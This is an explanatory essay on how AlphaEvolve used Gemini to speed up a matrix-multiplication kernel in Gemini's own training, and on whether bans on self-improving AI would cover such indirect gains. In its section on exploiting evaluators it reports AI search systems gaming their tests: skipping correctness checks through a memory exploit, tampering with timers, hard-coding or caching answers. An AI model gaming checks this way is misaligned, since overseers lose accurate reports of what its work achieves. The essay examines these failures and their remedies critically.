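# How AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of its own base models, and whether bans on self-modifying AI would cover it

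## What AlphaEvolve did for Gemini's training, and why it matters for bans

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini, Google's family of large language models, to improve computer programs. AlphaEvolve asks Gemini for changes to a program, tests each changed version automatically and keeps those that score well. In the announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the company reported gains in its data centres, chip design and AI training, "including training the large language models underlying AlphaEvolve itself". The training gain came from making one piece of code run 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%.

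A one per cent saving is small, and a team of engineers might have found it too, given a few months. It is unusual because a Gemini model helped to find it and it makes later Gemini models cheaper to produce, and later versions of AlphaEvolve can run on those models. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper accompanying the announcement, presents this as a novel case in which Gemini "optimizes its own training process".

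Some people who fear that AI could slip out of human control want to ban systems that improve or modify themselves. Such a law would have to define which activities it bans, and AlphaEvolve is hard to classify. Knowing what goes into training a model helps explain why.

### What a training run consists of

A modern large language model consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights. A program uses them to compute a guess about what comes next in a stretch of text. A training run sets the weights, starting from random values. Computers take a batch of text from a large collection, compute the model's guesses, measure how far these are from the real text, and work out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error. Then they shift every weight a little in the better direction and take the next batch. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months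 on thousands of chips. Later stages of training use other kinds of feedback, such as human ratings, but adjust the weights in much the same way.

Here, a system's base model means the language model it runs on, though researchers also use the term for a model fresh from its first stage of training. The version of AlphaEvolve in the white paper had two base models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is quick and supplies many ideas, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower and supplies better ones. Google has since moved on to the Gemini 4 series (Google, *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026*, 2026).

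Most of the arithmetic in a training run is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third. Ordinary processors are too slow for this at the scale of a training run, so laboratories use accelerators, chips that do many of these calculations in parallel. Google designs its own accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). A kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. A training run calls the same few kernels repeatedly, so even a slight inefficiency in one is expensive. The training infrastructure consists of the chips, the kernels, the schedulers that assign jobs to machines, and the data centres.

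Some of the choices behind a training run determine what the model learns, such as the training text, the number and arrangement of the weights, the measure of error, the rule for updating the weights, and the number of batches. The infrastructure determines how long training takes and how much it costs. For example, multiplying two grids of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion small multiplications. The chip's fast memory cannot hold everything at once, so the kernel cuts the work into blocks, which is called tiling. With badly chosen blocks, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data, but it still produces the same answer.

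For Gemini, AlphaEvolve improved a coded rule for choosing such blocks. Novikov and colleagues stress that the search changed only the tiling, not the mathematical operation, so the kernel's results stayed correct by construction.

The distinction between what a model learns and how much computing its training takes is a good one, but it needs two qualifications. First, computers round their results, so adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and two runs that differ only in tiling may end with different weights. These differences are noise and don't push the model in any particular direction. Second, and more importantly, a faster kernel leaves what the model learns unaffected only if Google keeps to its original training plan. If it uses the saved chip time for more text, a larger model or extra experiments, the saving changes what some later model learns.

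### From FunSearch to Google Cloud

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind presented in 2023. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described it in *Nature*. Like AlphaEvolve, FunSearch paired a language model with an automatic test, and it produced new results on an open mathematical problem. But it could rework only a single Python function of ten to twenty lines, and it needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and it can rework whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language.

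Novikov and colleagues also note that FunSearch used small language models and got no benefit from larger ones, while AlphaEvolve gets better results from better models. If FunSearch had found a faster way to train language models, the resulting stronger models would not have made it any better at finding the next speed-up. Without the link between better models and better results, AlphaEvolve's training speed-ups would do little to help it find more.

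An early version of AlphaEvolve found a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025, it said the rule had been "in production for over a year", so Google was using it by the spring of 2024 at the latest. An authority that relied on public announcements would have learned of this at least a year late.

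Google began offering the system as a product in December 2025, when *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview for selected customers. It repeated the May figures for Gemini's training unchanged. Google DeepMind's report on the first year, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published on 7 May 2026, called the system "a core component of our infrastructure" and said the company regularly used it to design the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, spoke of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The report's other new results included a better rule for deciding what to keep in a computer's quick-access memory, found in two days where people had previously needed months. The report gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the public evidence on that point still dates from May 2025.

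AlphaEvolve became generally available on 9 July 2026. Customers supply a starting program and an evaluator, which is the test that scores each candidate program (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). One early customer, the payments company Klarna, used AlphaEvolve on the training of one of its own largest models. The search went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks and doubled the training speed. Companies can therefore now buy AI that speeds up the training of other AI. But AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, not on Klarna's model, so it benefits from faster training only when that training serves Gemini.

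At the end of November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over as head of Google DeepMind in August, told the *Financial Times* that recent gains in Gemini as a whole owed something to recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems help to build their successors. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) and Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reported his remarks. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026), a second-hand account, adds that models already test hypotheses, train trial models and evaluate the results in parts of the research process, and that AI agents directly control a share of the computing power Google reserves for Gemini. There is no fully automatic process for producing the next Gemini.

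If that account is right, the work goes well beyond AlphaEvolve's tiling rule. An agent that trains trial models and compares them can influence what the next Gemini learns, as well as what it costs. But Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the size of the effect, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), and he did not fully describe the process. AlphaEvolve's method and results are published, so it is a much better case for testing a definition, even though Google now claims to do something more far-reaching.

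### What a ban on self-modifying AI is meant to prevent

Restriction proposals are published plans, treaty drafts, statements or bills that would forbid or limit some kinds of AI development. Their wording varies. The basic worry behind a ban on self-improving AI is that the systems will improve faster than people can check them.

To see how that could happen, suppose that people need three months to test a new model properly, that the first successor takes twelve months to arrive, and that each model halves the wait for the next. The waits are then twelve months, six, three, one and a half, and so on. From the fourth wait onward, each new model arrives before people have finished testing the one before it, and the whole endless series of waits adds up to only twenty-four months. If each model instead cuts the wait by 1%, the wait takes 138 generations, or about 75 years, to fall from twelve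 months to three. Both processes are self-reinforcing, but only the one with large steps outpaces the testers within a few years.

Another concern, besides speed, is that a system that can rewrite itself may no longer be the system people tested, in which case people can learn little about it from those tests. Also, if a model with a hidden flaw in its goals does much of the work on its successor, it may pass the flaw on or make it harder to find.

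People in the industry take such worries seriously, including people who are not asking for a ban. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes in his newsletter a paper in which Facebook researchers called building self-improving AI "fraught with danger for humankind", through both misuse and misalignment (an AI system having goals its makers did not intend). The researchers would rather have humans and AI systems do the research together, which Clark thinks is sensible but possibly hard to achieve. Mathur reports that Kavukcuoglu, who credits self-improvement with part of Gemini's progress, also told the *Financial Times* that Google would keep human oversight of the process, and cited the risk of losing control.

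The phrase "self-modifying AI" most naturally suggests a system that changes its own weights, its own code or its scaffold, which is the program around a model that sends it prompts and handles its answers. We can call this direct self-modification. Novikov and colleagues mention an example by Surina and colleagues, who ran an evolutionary search much like AlphaEvolve's but kept adjusting the language model's weights during the search.

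In indirect self-improvement, a system improves something outside itself, which makes its successors better or cheaper. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's training is of this kind. The Gemini models that proposed the new tiling rule kept the same weights, and the benefit went to the training of other models. AlphaEvolve is not purely indirect, because an optional feature lets Gemini write and refine some of the instructions in its own prompts, which is a small change to the scaffold. But the savings in Gemini's training came from changes to code outside AlphaEvolve.

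There is a decent argument that the distinction matters for what a ban is supposed to achieve. On the indirect route, people choose the program to improve, write the evaluator, decide whether to use the result, and start the next training run. Dmitrii Batkovich of the software company JetBrains, one of the customers whom Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote, says that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". The next model is also a separate object, which people can test before they release it. The counterargument is that the series of shrinking waits above does not depend on where the improvement takes place. If better infrastructure shortened every wait by half, the testers would fall behind just as fast as if the models had rewritten their own weights, and requiring human approval at each step would not give them more time.

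Google's own wording does not help much here. Pushmeet Kohli, who heads science at Google DeepMind, writes of bringing "the power of self-improving algorithms" to more real-world problems, in a passage that also covers supply chains and warehouse design. A court could hardly base a prohibition on such a loose phrase.

One question is whether gains that reach a system's successors through training infrastructure are a form of self-improvement. Another is whether the bans people have actually proposed cover them. The answers could differ, because a ban could be worded broadly enough to cover AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini even if nobody would call that work self-improvement, or narrowly enough to miss it even if everybody would.

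## How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs

AlphaEvolve improves programs by trial and selection. Before a search starts, a person supplies a working program, writes the evaluator, and marks each block of code that may change with one comment line above it and one below. The rest of the code stays fixed and connects the changed blocks to the evaluator. The starting program must be complete, but it can be very crude. Google DeepMind mentions functions that only return a constant.

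The evaluator is usually a Python function that takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. If the aim is to find the largest network with some property, the evaluator runs the candidate, checks that the network it produces has the property, and returns the network's size. If the aim is speed, the evaluator can time the candidate and return the negative of its running time. Some evaluators take much longer because they train and test a machine-learning model for each candidate.

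### One cycle of the search

A control program of six lines runs the search. It repeats the following steps, with many cycles under way at once:

1. Pick a parent program from the database of earlier candidates, along with a few other programs as inspirations.
2. Build a prompt out of them.
3. Send the prompt to a Gemini model, which returns a set of edits.
4. Apply the edits to the parent to get a child program.
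5. Run the evaluator on the child.
6. Store the child in the database with its scores.

Google DeepMind illustrates this with a program that trains a network to recognise images. The prompt contains an instruction to act as an expert software developer, along with two programs and their scores. The older program labels 79.6% of images correctly, and the parent labels 86.2%. Gemini's reply describes the parent's network as rather simple and proposes enlarging it from three blocks to six and changing the rule for updating its weights. For each change, Gemini writes the exact code to find and the code to replace it with. AlphaEvolve makes the replacements and sends the child to the evaluator. If the program is short, Gemini can instead rewrite it in full.

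Users can add equations, research papers or advice to the prompt. Gemini's weights stay fixed, so progress accumulates in the database, which supplies better examples for later prompts.

AlphaEvolve's database keeps a varied set of programs, because a search that only made small changes to the best program so far would stall once none of them helped, even if a quite different design could do much better. To keep this variety, it borrows from two older methods. The first, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into cells by their features and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as example features. A 40-line program that scores 70 can survive alongside a 300-line program that scores 80 because they are in different cells. The second method divides the programs into "islands" that evolve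 separately and occasionally exchange good programs, which keeps one early success from taking over every island. Google DeepMind says only that its algorithm is inspired by a combination of the two, and the white paper doesn't give the details.

Scoring candidates on several measures also keeps the collection varied. Google DeepMind found that this often improved results even when users cared about only one measure, perhaps because programs that excel in different ways give Gemini more ideas.

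Testing a single candidate can take on the order of 100 hours of computing time, spread over many machines. Users can therefore arrange the tests in a cascade of rising difficulty, where a candidate reaches the next stage only if it did well in all the earlier ones. For example, fully testing 2,000 candidates at 100 hours each would take 200,000 hours. If a one-hour test first eliminates 90% of them, the total falls to 22,000 hours. However, a cascade also discards programs that do badly on the easy tests but would have done well on the hard ones.

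### Stronger and weaker models

AlphaEvolve mixes the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash with the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to balance the number of ideas against their quality. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) compared a strong model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per unit of text read and a thirtieth as much per unit written. On a fairly simple problem in mathematical analysis, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls to get equally good results but still cost much less overall, and beating the best published result took only a few dollars' worth of calls. On a harder problem in finite geometry, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. Searches that used only the strong model also sometimes did worse than searches that mixed in a weaker one, probably because the weaker model's suggestions,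 though worse on average, differ from the strong model's.

Google DeepMind ran a broader set of experiments, called ablations, on two mathematical tasks, removing one part of AlphaEvolve at a time. One task was to find ways of multiplying small matrices with fewer multiplications. The other was the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping.

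On the matrix task, Google DeepMind tried five reduced versions of the system:

- One gave Gemini the same starting program every time, so that nothing accumulated.
- One left the background information about the problem out of the prompts.
- One switched off the option that lets Gemini write part of its own instructions.
- One allowed changes to a single function instead of the whole file.
- One used a single small model in place of the mixture.

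On the kissing number task, Google DeepMind tested only the first two reduced versions. The full system beat every reduced version, and the company concluded that each part contributes significantly. It published the results as curves averaged over three runs and gave no figures for how much each part contributed.

The small-model result matters most here, because AlphaEvolve's training speed-ups can compound only if better models give it better results. The ablation supports that link only weakly. It covers one mathematical task, and it replaced a mixture of models with a single small one, so it changed the variety of the suggestions as well as their quality. The comparison by Georgiev and colleagues is better evidence, because it compares one model directly with another. A stronger model helps by an amount that depends on the problem. On an easy problem it halves the number of calls, and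 on a hard one it may find things that a weaker model doesn't. Neither experiment measured the effect of replacing one generation of Gemini with the next, or used a task from Google's training infrastructure.

### What people decide and what AlphaEvolve decides

People choose the problem, supply the starting program, mark the code that may change, and define the evaluator. They also choose the models, background information and computing budget, and decide at the end whether to deploy the result. AlphaEvolve selects which earlier programs to build on and assembles the prompts, and Gemini generates the changes. The scores and the database rules determine which candidates influence later ones.

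AlphaEvolve cannot alter the evaluator. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues state this in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), their study of 11 mathematicians who used the system for three months. The mathematician Gergely Bérczi makes the same point in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), calling the separation between the fixed test and the changing code crucial.

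However, people don't always write the evaluator themselves any more. In the interface that Bäuerle and colleagues built, the user describes a problem in ordinary language and an AI assistant drafts the starting program and the evaluator. The user can edit both and try them out before the search begins, and a second AI program checks the evaluator for known weaknesses. A person still approves the evaluator, but may not have written any of it. AlphaEvolve can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity, and these grades can count towards a candidate's score.

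People also revise the setup between runs. The 11 mathematicians set up more than 2,300 experiments, or about 210 each, and usually ran more than one for a given problem. They typically began with short runs, saw what went wrong, and changed the setup before starting runs that lasted several days. A Google DeepMind team worked similarly when it used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small programs that monitor what goes on inside a language model. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the team did a small run, checked the results against measures the search had not used, and worked out why they lagged behind before doing a larger run. Its main search tried about 2,500 designs.

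### How a search can exploit its evaluator

Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. Without a test that a computer can run, AlphaEvolve can't choose between programs. The test also has to reward partial progress. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another. If the evaluator only counts touching pairs, moving two cylinders closer together doesn't improve the score until they touch. Scoring the distances between cylinders instead made the search faster and more successful.

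A worse problem is that the search optimises whatever the evaluator measures, which may not be what its author intended. Suppose a mathematician wants a curve that stays above zero everywhere, and the evaluator checks it at a thousand points. A curve that dips below zero between two of those points will still pass, and if the dip improves the score, the search will tend to find it. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps like this, as well as errors made by cheap language models that were part of a test.

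Researchers call this reward hacking, and Bäuerle and colleagues describe it as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. One of their mathematicians reported that the system had created a new type of list and redefined its length. Another said that when a search seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. The automatic check for weak evaluators caught some of these problems before the searches began, but new ones appeared during them.

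The same thing has happened with code that matters for training. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia's chips. The company claimed the system could make operations run 10 to 100 times faster than in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, but outsiders could not confirm the gains. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana then admitted the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" which sometimes let it avoid the check for correctness.

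Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), found kernels that achieved fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times by exploiting loopholes in KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) explains two such loopholes. KernelBench ran a correct kernel before the candidate, so the candidate could reuse the finished answer instead of computing it. Some tests were also too weak. One used softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one, and then took the average. The average of *n* shares is always 1/*n*, so a kernel could ignore its input, return that constant and pass. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), other kernels had answers for particular inputs built into them. Sakana responded with a stricter set of tests.

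A loophole in the test does more damage in an evolutionary search, because the search often picks a program with a falsely high score as a parent. New programs derived from it inherit the exploit, and soon nearly all of the search's effort goes into programs that use it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) presents a system called Vesper, which has a separate AI agent read each candidate program after the test and bars those suspected of cheating from becoming parents.

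The problem persists with newer models. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels, automatic checks rejected 589 submissions by an AI agent, or 14.5% of the total. The most common trick was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required. Other kernels tampered with the clock so that it showed a shorter time. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (August 2026) describes kernels that stored their answers on the first run and returned them on later runs. In that project, people set the tests and the rules against cheating but did not review the kernel code.

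AlphaEvolve had much less opportunity for such tricks when it worked on the Gemini kernel, because it could change only the tiling, whereas Sakana's system wrote whole kernels, which could produce wrong answers. Which code the search is allowed to change can therefore matter as much as the evaluator.

### What these searches evolve

Even a sound score doesn't show whether a search found a new method or just adjusted some numbers in an old one. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 searches by four publicly available systems that resemble AlphaEvolve. The searches used five language models and covered 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. Each search ran for 100 steps.

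The most common kind of edit was hyperparameter tuning, which changes numerical settings such as a step size. Edits that brought in an outside software library, made the program more efficient or changed its overall design were less common but the most likely to raise the score. In a typical search, about 30% of the added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. The winning program was usually only four to six generations removed from the starting program, so most of the steps went into branches that did not produce it.

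Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from partway through the mathematical searches and tuned only their numbers, using Bayesian optimisation. With 24 trials per program, this matched or beat the search's final result for 13 of 15 programs, so an ordinary tuning method could have produced most of the later steps' improvement. On the programming tasks, the researchers compared scores on the public tests, which guided the search, with scores on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that their programs fitted the public test too closely and did not do correspondingly well on the hidden one.

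These results may not carry over to AlphaEvolve, which typically tries thousands of candidates rather than a hundred. But they raise the question of whether its gains also come mainly from adjusting numbers. Google DeepMind's ablations don't answer this, because they include no comparison with ordinary tuning. The answer would affect the feedback argument, since a stronger Gemini probably adds little to a gain that comes mainly from adjusting numbers.

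### Ernest Davis's criticisms

Soon after AlphaEvolve was announced, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed it in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025). He was impressed by the range of problems it worked on and by how many fewer samples it needed than FunSearch, but he thought Google DeepMind had oversold it.

The white paper claims that AlphaEvolve can work in any programming language. It describes a change to a chip circuit written in Verilog, the standard language of hardware engineers, and changes to the intermediate code that a compiler generates when it translates a program for a chip. Davis is therefore mistaken to complain that he could find no sign of AlphaEvolve producing code in anything but Python, and he lists the speed-ups from the compiler work among the results that impressed him. He also asked what the extra languages are good for. In these two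 cases, they let AlphaEvolve work directly on the code that the engineers wanted to improve, and Google DeepMind says that proposing changes in Verilog made it easier for hardware engineers to trust and adopt them.

Davis also objects to the word "agent" in the white paper's title. He argues that an agent acts, as a thermostat does when it turns on the furnace, and that AlphaEvolve, like a desk calculator, is "in no sense an agent". This goes too far, because unlike a desk calculator, AlphaEvolve can run for days, execute the code that Gemini writes, and choose its next step based on the results. But Davis is right that a search has no effect on the outside world by itself. An improved kernel does nothing for Gemini until Google puts it to use.

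His most important criticism is that Google DeepMind did not disclose how much human time the results took, how many attempts with different settings it made, or how much computing it used. AlphaEvolve has many optional settings, and finding the right ones may take a lot of skill and experiment. Google DeepMind had also tried more than 50 mathematical problems but had published the statements of only the 13 on which AlphaEvolve beat the best known result.

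Georgiev and colleagues, who include Adam Zsolt Wagner of Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao, answered part of this five months later. They reported on all 67 problems they had tried, including failures and brief attempts. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. They found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user knew the subject. On one geometry problem, it found only weak constructions until the researchers told it that a better one was possible, and then it immediately found much better ones. Bäuerle and colleagues later reported that in-house experts spent many months learning how to frame problems so that AlphaEvolve could solve them, which also supports Davis's point.

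All of this concerns mathematics. For Google's own infrastructure, the white paper doesn't report how many searches failed, how much computing power the successful ones used, or how long engineers spent on the evaluators. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the saving in Gemini's training came from Gemini and how much came from the people who set up the search.

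## The matrix-multiplication kernel in Gemini's training

The rule that AlphaEvolve rewrote for Gemini only sets the size of the blocks in a matrix multiplication, but that choice can easily make a kernel 23% faster.

### Why the size of the tiles matters

A TPU has a large main memory and a much smaller fast memory beside its arithmetic unit. The fast memory can feed the arithmetic unit about 22 times as quickly as the main memory can, according to *How to Think About TPUs*, part of How To Scale Your Model, an online guide to running large models. A kernel therefore copies one block, or tile, of each matrix into the fast memory, multiplies the two tiles, and copies the result back to the main memory.

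Two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers take up about 34 megabytes each, at two bytes per number. Google builds Gemini on JAX, a software library with an extension called Pallas for writing kernels. JAX's *Writing TPU kernels with Pallas* gives the size of the fast memory as 16 megabytes or more. On a chip with 16 megabytes, the fast memory is too small for even one of these matrices.

Suppose the kernel uses square tiles that are *b* numbers wide, and call the width of the matrices *n*. To compute one tile of the result, the kernel needs a strip of *b* rows from the first matrix and a strip of *b* columns from the second. Each strip holds *bn* numbers, so one tile of the result costs 2*bn* loads from main memory. The result has (*n*/*b*)² tiles, and the total is

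2*bn* × (*n*/*b*)² = 2*n*³/*b*.

For *n* = 4,096 and *b* = 128, this comes to about 1.07 billion numbers. Tiles of 256 halve that total, because each number loaded into fast memory takes part in twice as many multiplications.

Fewer loads save time only if loading takes longer than the arithmetic, because the chip can do both at once. How To Scale Your Model lists the TPU v5p, a training chip, at 459 trillion operations per second and 2.8 trillion bytes per second from main memory. The example takes about 137 billion operations (a multiplication and an addition for each of the 69 billion steps), so the arithmetic takes about 0.30 milliseconds. With tiles of 128, loading takes 0.77 milliseconds, and the arithmetic unit is idle about 60% of the time. With tiles of 512, loading takes 0.19 milliseconds, which is less than the arithmetic, so even larger tiles would save no more time.

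Large tiles have two drawbacks. The first is that they take up more space, since doubling the sides of a tile quadruples its size. The fast memory has to hold the current pair of tiles, the next pair being loaded, and the unfinished tile of the result, which is usually stored at higher precision. Together these take about 12 megabytes for tiles 1,024 wide and 48 megabytes for tiles 2,048 wide.

The kernel also wastes work when the matrix width isn't a multiple of the tile width. A matrix 1,100 numbers wide needs five tiles of 256, which span 1,280. The chip does the full work for all five, so 14% of that work is wasted on empty space. Nine tiles of 128 span 1,152 and waste 4.5%.

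| Tile width | Numbers loaded, 4,096-wide matrices | Loading time, TPU v5p | Work wasted, width of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.07 billion | 0.77 ms | 4.5% |
| 256 | 0.54 billion | 0.38 ms | 14% |
| 512 | 0.27 billion | 0.19 ms | 28% |
| 1,024 | 0.13 billion | 0.10 ms | 46% |

These figures are idealised, but real chips show the same effects, sometimes abruptly. Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives an example with tiles 128 columns wide. A matrix with 128 columns fills its tiles exactly, but one with 136 needs a second tile in each row, and only 6.25% of that tile contains useful data. Nvidia's A100 chip can work on 108 such tiles at once, so a multiplication that produces a 1,536-column matrix in 108 tiles finishes in one round. Adding eight columns raises the number of tiles to 117, and the last nine need a second round, which roughly doubles the running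 time.

The best tile depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip. Google DeepMind lists other things an engineer has to know, including how much memory the neighbouring operations need, which extra operations the kernel performs, and how the compiler behaves. The engineer also has to choose each of the tile's three dimensions, since a tile need not be square.

Engineers usually choose tile sizes by autotuning or by using a heuristic. Autotuning means timing many tilings for a given shape and keeping the fastest, but every new shape needs another round of timing, which interrupts the researchers' work. A heuristic is a rule that immediately returns tile sizes for any shape. A good one is more convenient, but writing it requires someone who understands both the kernel and the chip.

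### What AlphaEvolve changed

Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve the heuristic that sets tile sizes for one Pallas kernel, which the company describes only as "an important matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini". The search loop generated new versions of the heuristic, and the evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs using each version's tile sizes.

Tile sizes are easy to separate from the rest of a kernel. In JAX's *Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell*, a tutorial for Nvidia chips, the example code keeps them in a small block of settings, apart from the multiplication code. At worst, a bad choice of settings makes such a kernel slow or stops it from running because the tiles don't fit.

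Google DeepMind automatically collected the matrix shapes from the kernel's users and split them in half. The search optimised the running time on one half, and the company tested the rule on the other half, which contained shapes not used in the search. This is a sensible guard against overfitting, which Pelleriti and colleagues found in similar systems. But both halves came from the same users at the same time, so the test doesn't show how well the rule would work on the shapes in a later model with a different design.

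The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the existing one, which experts had written, and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. Google put it into production. The company also reports that the engineering time needed for this work fell to days, from "several months of dedicated engineering effort" according to the white paper but from weeks according to Google DeepMind's announcement. Either way, this saving could matter more than the 1%, because engineers face the same job with every new chip and every important kernel.

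Google DeepMind doesn't report how close the old and new rules come to the best tiling for each shape, which a thorough autotuner can find or nearly match. If the old rule was poor, the 23% gain may have been fairly easy to get. The missing comparison also bears on whether AlphaEvolve finds new methods or mostly adjusts numbers. A tiling rule exists to set numbers, so this is a tuning gain, but the search produced a rule that sets them well for shapes nobody has timed.

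### How much of the training time the kernel takes

Google has not published the kernel's share of Gemini's training time, but the two percentages give an estimate. Call the share *f*. A kernel that runs 23% faster needs 1/1.23 of the time it needed before, or about 81%. It saves the remaining 19% of its own running time, and this has to equal 1% of the whole training run:

*f* × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, so *f* ≈ 5.3%.

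If Google means that the kernel takes 23% less time, the equation is *f* × 0.23 = 0.01 and the share is 4.3%. Rounding adds more uncertainty, because a reported saving of 1% could be from 0.5% to 1.5%, which on the first reading puts the share between 2.7% and 8%. The estimate also assumes that the average of 23% gives most weight to the shapes that take the most time, and that the chips don't do other work while they wait for this kernel.

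Even with these doubts, the kernel clearly takes up only a small part of the training run, which limits how much time a faster kernel can save (Amdahl's law). If its share is 5.3%, doubling its speed would have saved 2.7% of the training time, and a kernel that took no time at all would have saved 5.3%. A second speed-up of 23% would save less than the first, about 0.8%, because the kernel now takes up a smaller share of the run. Bigger savings would have to come from other parts of the training infrastructure.

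The kernel's share is only 5%, even though most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, probably because other kernels or the compiler's own code perform the rest of Gemini's matrix multiplications. *Optimizing with Pallas kernels*, part of the documentation for MaxText, an open library for training language models, describes where engineers use special kernels. One example is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to only a few of its many sub-networks. The resulting matrices have irregular shapes, and padding them to a standard size would waste computation. It is not public whether the Gemini kernel is of this type.

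### The 48-multiplication algorithm is a different result

AlphaEvolve also found a new algorithm for multiplying matrices, but that algorithm is not what made Gemini's training faster.

Multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice reduces the 4 by 4 case to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 when the entries are complex numbers, which Google DeepMind calls the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. AlphaTensor, an earlier system the company built specifically for such problems, had improved the 4 by 4 case only for binary arithmetic.

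AlphaEvolve reached this result by rewriting a program that uses numerical optimisation to search for multiplication algorithms. Over 15 successive changes, it revised the program's starting values, measure of error and rule for taking steps. The improved program then found the algorithm. Google DeepMind reports 14 improvements on the best known algorithms across all the matrix sizes it tried.

Google DeepMind doesn't claim to use the 48-multiplication algorithm in training, and there are good reasons to doubt it would help. A TPU's arithmetic unit has fixed circuits that multiply blocks 128 numbers wide by the ordinary method, so a kernel can't make it use an algorithm for 4 by 4 matrices instead. A kernel could treat large blocks as the 16 entries of a 4 by 4 matrix, but then it would have to do many extra additions and move more data. The algorithm also relies on complex numbers, while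 training uses real ones, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications.

The tiling rule makes no use of such tricks, and the chip still performs every multiplication of the ordinary method.

### What outsiders cannot check

The 23% kernel speed-up and the 1% reduction in training time are Google's own figures. Nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement, because Google DeepMind's white paper includes AlphaEvolve's full data-centre rule but not the tiling rule, the kernel or the matrix shapes. It also isn't clear whether Google measured the 1% or calculated it. The white paper's phrase "a corresponding 1% reduction" could mean that someone multiplied the kernel's speed-up by its share of the running time. Google describes measurements made after deployment for the data-centre rule, but not for the kernel.

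Google doesn't name the version of Gemini that benefited or the generation of TPU. According to the white paper's abstract, AlphaEvolve sped up the training of "the LLM underpinning AlphaEvolve itself". This can't be literally true of a single finished model, because a model must be trained before it can propose code. The version of AlphaEvolve in the white paper ran on Gemini 2.0. Perhaps an earlier Gemini found the rule and Gemini 2.0 benefited, or Gemini 2.0 found it and a later model benefited. The public evidence shows only that Gemini models helped speed up the training of Gemini models.

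None of this is a strong reason to disbelieve the figures. A company that wanted to exaggerate would probably have claimed more than 1%, and other groups have since beaten expert-written kernels by similar margins.

### Systems that write whole kernels

Newer systems write the whole kernel instead of only choosing the tile sizes. Their developers often report much larger speed-ups, but these figures depend heavily on the baseline.

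*KernelEvolve* (Meta's KernelEvolve Team, 2026) describes a system that Meta uses to write kernels for the models that choose advertisements. Meta runs these models on chips from Nvidia and AMD and on its own MTIA chips. An expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one of these platforms, while KernelEvolve takes hours. It builds up a graph of candidate kernels, picks promising ones to develop further, and gives the language model documentation on the chip. The documentation matters most for MTIA, because the text that language models learn from doesn't include Meta's private chip designs. A candidate scores zero if it gives wrong answers; otherwise, its score is the running time of the standard code divided by its own.

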